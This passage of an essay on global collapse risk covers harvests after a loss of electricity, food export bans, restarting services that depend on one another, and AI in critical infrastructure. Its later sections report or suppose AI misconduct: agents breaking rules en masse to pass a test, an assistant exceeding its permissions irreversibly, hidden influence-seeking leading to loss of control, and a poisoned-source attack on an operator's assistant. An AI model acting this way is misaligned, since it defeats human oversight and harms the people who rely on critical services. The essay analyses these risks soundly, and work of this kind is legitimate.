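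His hypothesis relies heavily on the word "indefinitely". Even a constant risk of 0.01% a year makes collapse almost certain eventually, but over a century it adds up to only 1%, compared with 63% for a constant risk of 1% a year. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of collapse ever happening would be about 18%. So the hypothesis depends on whether people keep adding fragility faster than they remove it, and Manheim does not measure either rate.

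### A world without electricity or industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) model in detail a global loss of electricity and industry. They consider four possible causes: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks on power grids; and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home.

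No past event has come close to a worldwide loss of electricity. A solar storm blacked out Quebec in March 1989, but most customers had power again within about nine hours. In December 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. According to Moersdorf and colleagues, one nuclear explosion could affect the entire contiguous United States, but damaging grids on every continent would take many explosions. They chose the global scenario to study the worst case.

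To estimate what would happen to harvests, they used data from around 2010 on wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world's cropland into cells less than 10 km across and fitted an equation to each crop:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil.

The equation gives the logarithm of the yield, so removing an input reduces the yield by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers then replaced today's inputs with the amounts they expected farmers to have after the catastrophe.

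| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About 12% of normal, from surplus stocks | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Farm machinery | Normal use, from fuel stocks | None |
| Manure | Only from cattle kept as draft animals | The same |
| Irrigation | Only where it needs no powered pumps | The same |

The researchers' assumption about fuel is optimistic. World diesel stocks are equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so a year of farming would take about three quarters of the diesel. The researchers set aside petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries also need diesel.

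The manure would replace little of the lost fertiliser. Each animal produces about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, so one animal for every five hectares would supply only 8 kg per hectare.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

In the later years, yields would fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by 44% in Europe and South America. Some areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose up to 75%. Africa would lose only about 26%, because its farmers already use fewer industrial inputs.

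These figures are rough. The equation compares places that use different amounts of each input today, but these places also differ in ways it leaves out. For rice, it implies that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues find surprising and think may be due to poor data. They also had to leave out the supply of seeds, farmers' knowledge of older methods and the health of draft animals, and they expect that most of the missing factors would make the losses larger. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a 60% loss.

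If crop yields fell by 35–48%, people could still get about as many calories from crops as they do now if they ate nearly all of what remained, though they would lose most of their meat and milk. Jehn and colleagues cite a finding that only 55% of the world's crop calories now reach people directly, since much of the rest feeds animals. After such losses, between 52 and 65 of every 100 calories now grown would remain.

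That would work only if people could move food from farms to cities, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues. Whether people starved might depend on transport at least as much as on the harvest. The first year would be especially valuable because people could build carts and tools and learn new farming methods while the machines still ran.

### How export bans spread a food shortage

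Food trade can break down even when farms and ports are working. India restricted its rice exports in October 2007, and Vietnam and other countries followed. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy more before supplies got tighter. The world price of rice roughly tripled in about six months, although the harvest had been good.

Each export ban protected consumers at home but raised prices abroad, which gave the next government a reason to impose its own. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices. Homer-Dixon and colleagues report that higher food prices hurt tens of millions of people and temporarily increased malnutrition in poor countries.

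Rice prices fell in May 2008 after the United States agreed that Japan could sell rice from its stockpiles, although Japan then exported little of it. The Bank of England's offer to buy bonds in 2022 also calmed the market, because people stopped rushing to act before everyone else.

In 2015, Michael Puma and colleagues used data on the wheat and rice trade from 1992 to 2009 to simulate large crop failures in Europe and Asia. The number of trade links had doubled over that period. In the simulations, exporters sold less abroad when they ran short. After the Asian rice failure, the least developed countries lost an average of 8.2% of their staple food supply with the trade links of 1992–1996, and 14% with those of 2005–2009. For the European wheat failure, the loss rose from 8.9% to 11%. The losses grew because these countries had come to depend more on imports.

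Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) modelled several years of poor harvests after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In their model, grain stocks and trade absorbed most of the loss in the first year. By the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat had fallen by more than 20% in 71 countries, home to 1.3 billion people. In models of a worldwide loss of industry, most countries lose between a quarter and half of their food imports.

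The historical record is more reassuring. Jehn and colleagues looked for years between 1961 and 2023 in which crop production fell well below its trend. Countries lost an average of 29% in their worst year, and Botswana once lost 80%. Continent-wide losses above 5% occurred every 1.8 years on average, but a global loss that large occurred only once in 63 years. Bad harvests in one place usually coincide with normal ones elsewhere, and trade lets countries with normal harvests supply those with bad ones. Export bans are dangerous because they block this trade when countries need it most.

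### Restarting services that need one another

People could survive even a worldwide outage if they could repair it before supplies ran out. Repair would be difficult because the services it requires depend on one another.

| Service | What it needs to restart | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel, and communication between control rooms and crews | Hydroelectric and other stations that start unaided |
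| Fuel | Electricity for refineries, pipelines and pumps | Stored fuel, generators, hand pumps |
| Communications | Electricity, or diesel for generators | Batteries, radio, satellite phones |
| Payments | Electricity and communications | Cash, credit, rationing |

The items in the last column keep a restart possible despite this circular dependency, but many of them run out, so the length of the outage matters. Suppose crews can restart a regional grid in five days, but work at a third of that speed when they cannot phone one another. If phone masts have backup fuel for five days, power returns after five days. If they have fuel for only three, the remaining two days' work takes six days, so power returns after nine days instead of five.

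Engineers have seen parts of this circular dependence in practice. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations, although the cold did more damage. In Italy, the national control centre lost data from several regions while operators were restoring power after the 2003 blackout.

Physical damage would take far longer to repair. Large transformers are often custom-made, and Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that producing one takes 12–24 months when factories and their suppliers are working normally. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the local government put the hurricane's death toll at 2,975. Restoring power to nearly everyone took about 11 months, even with crews, equipment and money from the mainland United States. Outside help of this kind would not be available in a worldwide failure.

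### Reasons to doubt a global collapse

No cascade has collapsed the modern world economy, despite financial crises, wars, a pandemic and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In 2020 governments shut down much of normal life, but farms, power stations and water systems kept running.

The absence of a global collapse since 1945 rules out only a fairly high annual risk. If the risk had been 3.6% a year, the chance of getting through those 81 years without a collapse would have been only about 5%. At 1% a year, it would have been 44%. The many smaller cascades that stopped on their own are better evidence, because each could have spread further.

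Distance and local production have often kept failures from spreading. The Iberian blackout hardly affected the rest of Europe, and a cascade of line trips cannot reach a grid on another continent unless a line connects the two. The economic damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake weakened with each step along the supply chain. Many African farms would lose little if fertiliser factories closed.

Distance protects much less against a shared cause. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached computers around the world in 78 minutes, and a deadly virus can travel by plane. A global collapse is therefore more likely to begin with something that strikes many regions at once than with a local failure that spreads from one region to the next. Moersdorf and colleagues consider four causes, all of which strike many regions at once.

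Societies have also recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet towns, markets and governments survived. By the mid-1950s, Japan and West Germany were producing more than before the Second World War. But both had received substantial American aid, which supports Homer-Dixon and colleagues' point about outside help.

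### Recovery and extinction

A collapse would not necessarily lead to extinction. Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* considers how a collapse would affect humanity's long-term future. The effect depends on whether anyone survives, whether the survivors rebuild, and whether the society they build is worse than the one they lost.

In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether humanity would survive a catastrophe that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people. She concluded that extinction in the following decades would be unlikely even in the worst case, which would leave about 800,000 of today's population alive. Survivors would inherit supplies meant for far more people. If 90% of the population died suddenly, food that would have lasted everyone six months could last those left five years, except for what spoiled or was out of reach.

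The survivors would also live in many separate places. Suppose they formed 100 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 38,000. But they might all face the same threat, such as years of darkness after a nuclear war or a disease that kept spreading. If there were a 5% chance of a threat that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

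Past recoveries are weaker evidence about rebuilding than about survival. Most people in medieval Europe knew how to farm without machines, whereas few in rich countries do today. Manheim notes that firms discard old equipment and that skills disappear when older workers leave. Much of the easiest-to-reach coal and oil is also gone, although survivors would find large amounts of refined metal in abandoned buildings and vehicles.

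The loss of skills is uneven, though. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers are still in agriculture, many of them on small farms with little machinery. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that these farmers could teach others, but they would have to do so across continents, with no working phones and little transport, before food stocks ran out.

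## Whether AI in critical systems makes collapse more likely

A bad recommendation from an AI system does no harm until a person or another machine acts on it. The danger therefore depends on both how often AI is wrong and how much it controls. In 2025 and 2026, AI in power grids, hospitals and banks mostly gave advice, but it directly controlled some narrower tasks.

### How much AI controls

The clearest figures on AI use come from finance. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms were using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The fully autonomous share may have risen since then, because most of today's AI agents are newer than the survey.

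In 2024, 66% of American doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said they used AI, often for paperwork, up from 38% a year earlier. By mid-2025, US regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of which help doctors read scans. Grid operators have been more cautious. In 2025, California's operator announced a trial of AI that reads reports of equipment outages, and another operator, PJM, began working with Google on applications to connect new power stations. Mobile phone networks have automatically adjusted their antennas and signal strength for years, though mostly with software simpler than AI.

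Driverless taxis are the most visible case of direct control by AI. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, and stationary taxis blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

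The human backup failed because all the cars shared it. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help once every four hours, and each request takes three minutes to answer. That makes 200 requests an hour, which ten workers can handle if they are always busy. If a power cut makes every car need help twice an hour, the company needs 80 workers.

There is much less evidence about agents. A December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that most specialised in writing software or operating a computer. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) described agents as increasingly integrated into "mission-critical environments", which suggests that their use is growing but doesn't show how much they control. Official counts may also miss some use. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure,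 that staff may turn to unapproved AI tools for troubleshooting or writing code.

### Automated systems that fail together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how growing automation could end in a catastrophe that people cannot reverse. One of his scenarios has roughly these steps:

1. Companies and governments give AI more work because it performs well.
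2. People come to depend on it so heavily that they could not manage without it.
3. Training has given many of the systems a tendency to seek influence, which stays hidden because behaving well is the best way to gain more.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts normal controls, and some systems stop behaving well.
5. Their failures make the disruption worse, and more systems follow.
6. People cannot regain control.

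Step 3 has the least evidence. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of similarly trained agents broke the rules together, so training can apparently give many copies of a model the same bad habit. But those agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from hiding a lasting wish for influence.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't need step 3, because systems that share an ordinary fault could also fail together after a shock, as the taxis did. This version depends mostly on step 2, which does not yet seem to have happened in critical services. Grid operators ran their networks without the new AI tools until recently and could presumably do so again.

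### Small harms that wear down resilience

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that a catastrophe could also build up gradually. In her account, AI causes many separate harms, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption. Society can survive each one, but together they weaken its institutions and people's trust in them. Eventually society collapses after a shock it could otherwise have withstood.

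There is evidence for some of the individual harms, but very little evidence that they add up until they reach a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a similar process, in which damage to people's ability to make their own decisions accumulates across connected systems. It calls this "highly speculative" and notes that researchers have no method for measuring such combined effects.

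Much depends on how quickly societies repair the damage. Suppose a society can at first absorb a shock of 100 units, and AI removes 3 units of that capacity every year. If institutions repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year, the damage levels off at 30 units, where repairs match new damage. If they repair only 5%, it levels off at 60. The society could then absorb a shock of 70 units in the first case but only 40 in the second, so a shock of 50 would overwhelm it only if repairs were slow. Nobody has measured the rate of damage or repair in a real society, so the danger is possible, but there is no evidence here that any country is approaching it.

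### Losing the skill to work by hand

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators' skills fade when automation takes over routine work, because they get less practice. When the automation fails, they have to take over, often in conditions more difficult than any they have handled by hand.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew mishandled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. A 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that mental skills fade before manual ones. After long reliance on automation, airline pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. Those mental skills are closer to what a grid operator needs.

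The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites similar evidence from medicine. In a Polish study, doctors' rate of detecting bowel growths without AI fell from about 28% to 22% within a few months of their starting to use it. The study compared patients seen before and after the AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this kind of dependence "enfeeblement" when it spreads through society.

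The argument has the least evidence where it moves from individual doctors or pilots losing skills to an entire industry losing the ability to restore its services. But a loss of skill could be dangerous even while average reliability improves. Suppose AI cuts a utility's outages from ten a year to two, but its crews, now out of practice, take nine hours instead of three to restore power. Customers lose 18 hours of power a year instead of 30. But local clinics with eight hours of backup power would now run out twice a year, which never happened when outages lasted three hours.

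After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, the outage lasted only hours because crews drove to substations and switched equipment back on by hand. Utilities can preserve this manual skill with regular drills, although drills take staff time and reduce the savings from automation.

### How AI can prevent failures or speed up repair

Better weather forecasts could greatly help power grids, because outages occur in much larger groups during storms. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model that beat its physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. It kept the physics-based model running, which gives forecasters a backup built on different principles.

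AI can also find faults before they cause an outage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly found a flaw in time to stop attackers from exploiting it. AI may also help infrastructure companies rewrite their large amounts of old, insecure code. The same abilities help attackers, though, and according to the report it is unclear which side will gain more. The report also found little concrete evidence on how well most measures for making society more resilient work against AI risks.

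Some of the most useful improvements, such as automatic shunt reactors in Spain, do not require AI. If AI does make a grid safer, its owners may then run it closer to its limits.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn a new model into a product, and then customers have to reorganise their work around it. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals.

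Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through limited permissions, automatic cut-offs and audits as well as by watching each decision. They also want governments to focus on resilience, which helps against many kinds of failure even when nobody can predict which will happen.

The evidence from critical systems mostly supports their argument so far. Models have improved quickly since they made it, but the argument is about how quickly people put models in charge of important things, and the British survey and the grid operators' cautious trials fit it well. The largest infrastructure failures of 2026 also had ordinary causes. A badly fitted connector set off the Virginia event, and a war closed the Strait of Hormuz.

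However, slow adoption gives only limited protection. Attackers can use AI against a water company that doesn't use it, and data centres' power use can disturb the grid even if no AI controls the grid. Slow adoption also doesn't prevent eventual dependence. Electricity took decades to spread through factories and homes, and its worldwide loss is now one of the most plausible routes to a collapse.

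People can easily exaggerate the near-term danger. In early 2026, a technology consultancy predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down a G20 country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to the trade publication CybersecAsia. The press release announcing the prediction did not fully explain how the consultancy made it. Even if the prediction comes true, a national shutdown that engineers repair is an outage rather than a collapse.

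For now, AI probably adds more to the risk of collapse by helping attackers than by running infrastructure. That could change if companies give agents more work before testing how to manage without them.

### What governments advise about agents

On 1 May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. But they report that agents already "support mission-critical capabilities", so some organisations have evidently gone further than the agencies advise.

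The agencies describe how a cascade could develop among agents that plan work, look up information and carry out tasks. A small flaw makes the agents keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to one another. The extra messages overload the system, and parts of it begin to fail. Some agents then produce false information, which others accept as true. Finally, one agent picks a malicious tool, which gives harmful instructions to the rest. The early steps resemble the retry storms that keep cloud services overloaded, but the agents' messages can also be wrong.

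This example is constructed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that errors can pass from one agent to another and that agents built on the same model may fail together, but it found only limited evidence of this in deployed systems. The report used research published before December 2025. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided a large example, though it happened during a test and not in a working public service.

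Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns that testing agents one at a time does not reveal failures that arise when they interact. The joint guidance recommends several ways to contain such failures:

- Separate agents from one another, so that a failure in one has limited reach.
- Have people, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.
- Make agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.
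- Keep a way to undo what an agent has done.

A minor case shows why the last measure matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not reverse what it had done. The consequences would be more serious if an agent disconnected a substation.

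Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An operator who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row may not look closely at the next one. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check one another's work, but this will help less if the agents share a model.

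### A fault shared by grid and payment operators

Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident records and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it. Thapa and colleagues add that organisations that seem independent can be exposed to the same failure if they share an AI supplier.

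Suppose one company supplies an AI system to 40 grid operators and 60 payment firms on several continents. During a severe cold spell, a faulty update makes the system replace current data with averages from past years. The payment firms let it block suspicious transactions directly, so within minutes it rejects most purchases that differ from the average. The grid operators use it only for advice. It forecasts the demand of an ordinary winter evening, and those who trust it schedule too few power stations.

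AI in critical systems could cause serious outages, but a collapse would require much more to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step toward collapse needs its own evidence, because showing that a failure can start doesn't show that it will spread or last.

| What must also go wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The update reaches most customers before anyone notices the fault | Staged releases; customers using different suppliers |
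| Operators believe the wrong forecast, and payment firms cannot switch the system off | A second forecast made by a different method; a tested way to run payments without AI |
| The power shortage brings down whole grids on several continents | Spare generation; automatic disconnection of some customers |
| Crews cannot restart the grids within days | Power stations that start unaided; practice in manual operation |
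| The outage outlasts supplies of fuel and food | Stocks; cash and rationing; priority for hospitals and water |
| The means of repair are destroyed, and no intact region can help | Protective trips that do not depend on AI; spare transformers; regions that do not use the system |

Suppose each of these six things has a 10% chance of happening once the ones before it have happened. The chance that the faulty update leads to a collapse is then 1 in a million. Now suppose that 1 in 100 such faults coincides with a war or a major cyberattack, which raises each of the six chances to 50%. The overall chance rises to about 1 in 6,400, almost entirely because of those rare cases. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it would be a mistake to judge each safeguard only by how well it works on an ordinary day.

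AI could also make the safeguards fail together. If the supplier tests its updates with the same model that the grid operator uses to check the forecast and repair crews use to find the fault, one error in the model could defeat three of the protections in the table. Companies can avoid this by keeping at least one method at each stage that does not depend on the model, even if it is slower or less accurate.

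Repair can also depend on services that seem unrelated. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained disrupted because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. In the example, crews might know how to restart a power station but be unable to buy fuel for their vans. A utility could prepare by keeping its own fuel and arranging credit with local suppliers.

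The outcome in the last row of the table is the hardest to cause by accident. A bad forecast can black out a grid, but protective devices would normally save the transformers from lasting damage. The danger would be much greater if the AI, or an attacker acting through it, could change the settings of those devices. Grid operators therefore have good reason to keep protective equipment out of AI's control, even if they come to trust it with forecasting and scheduling.
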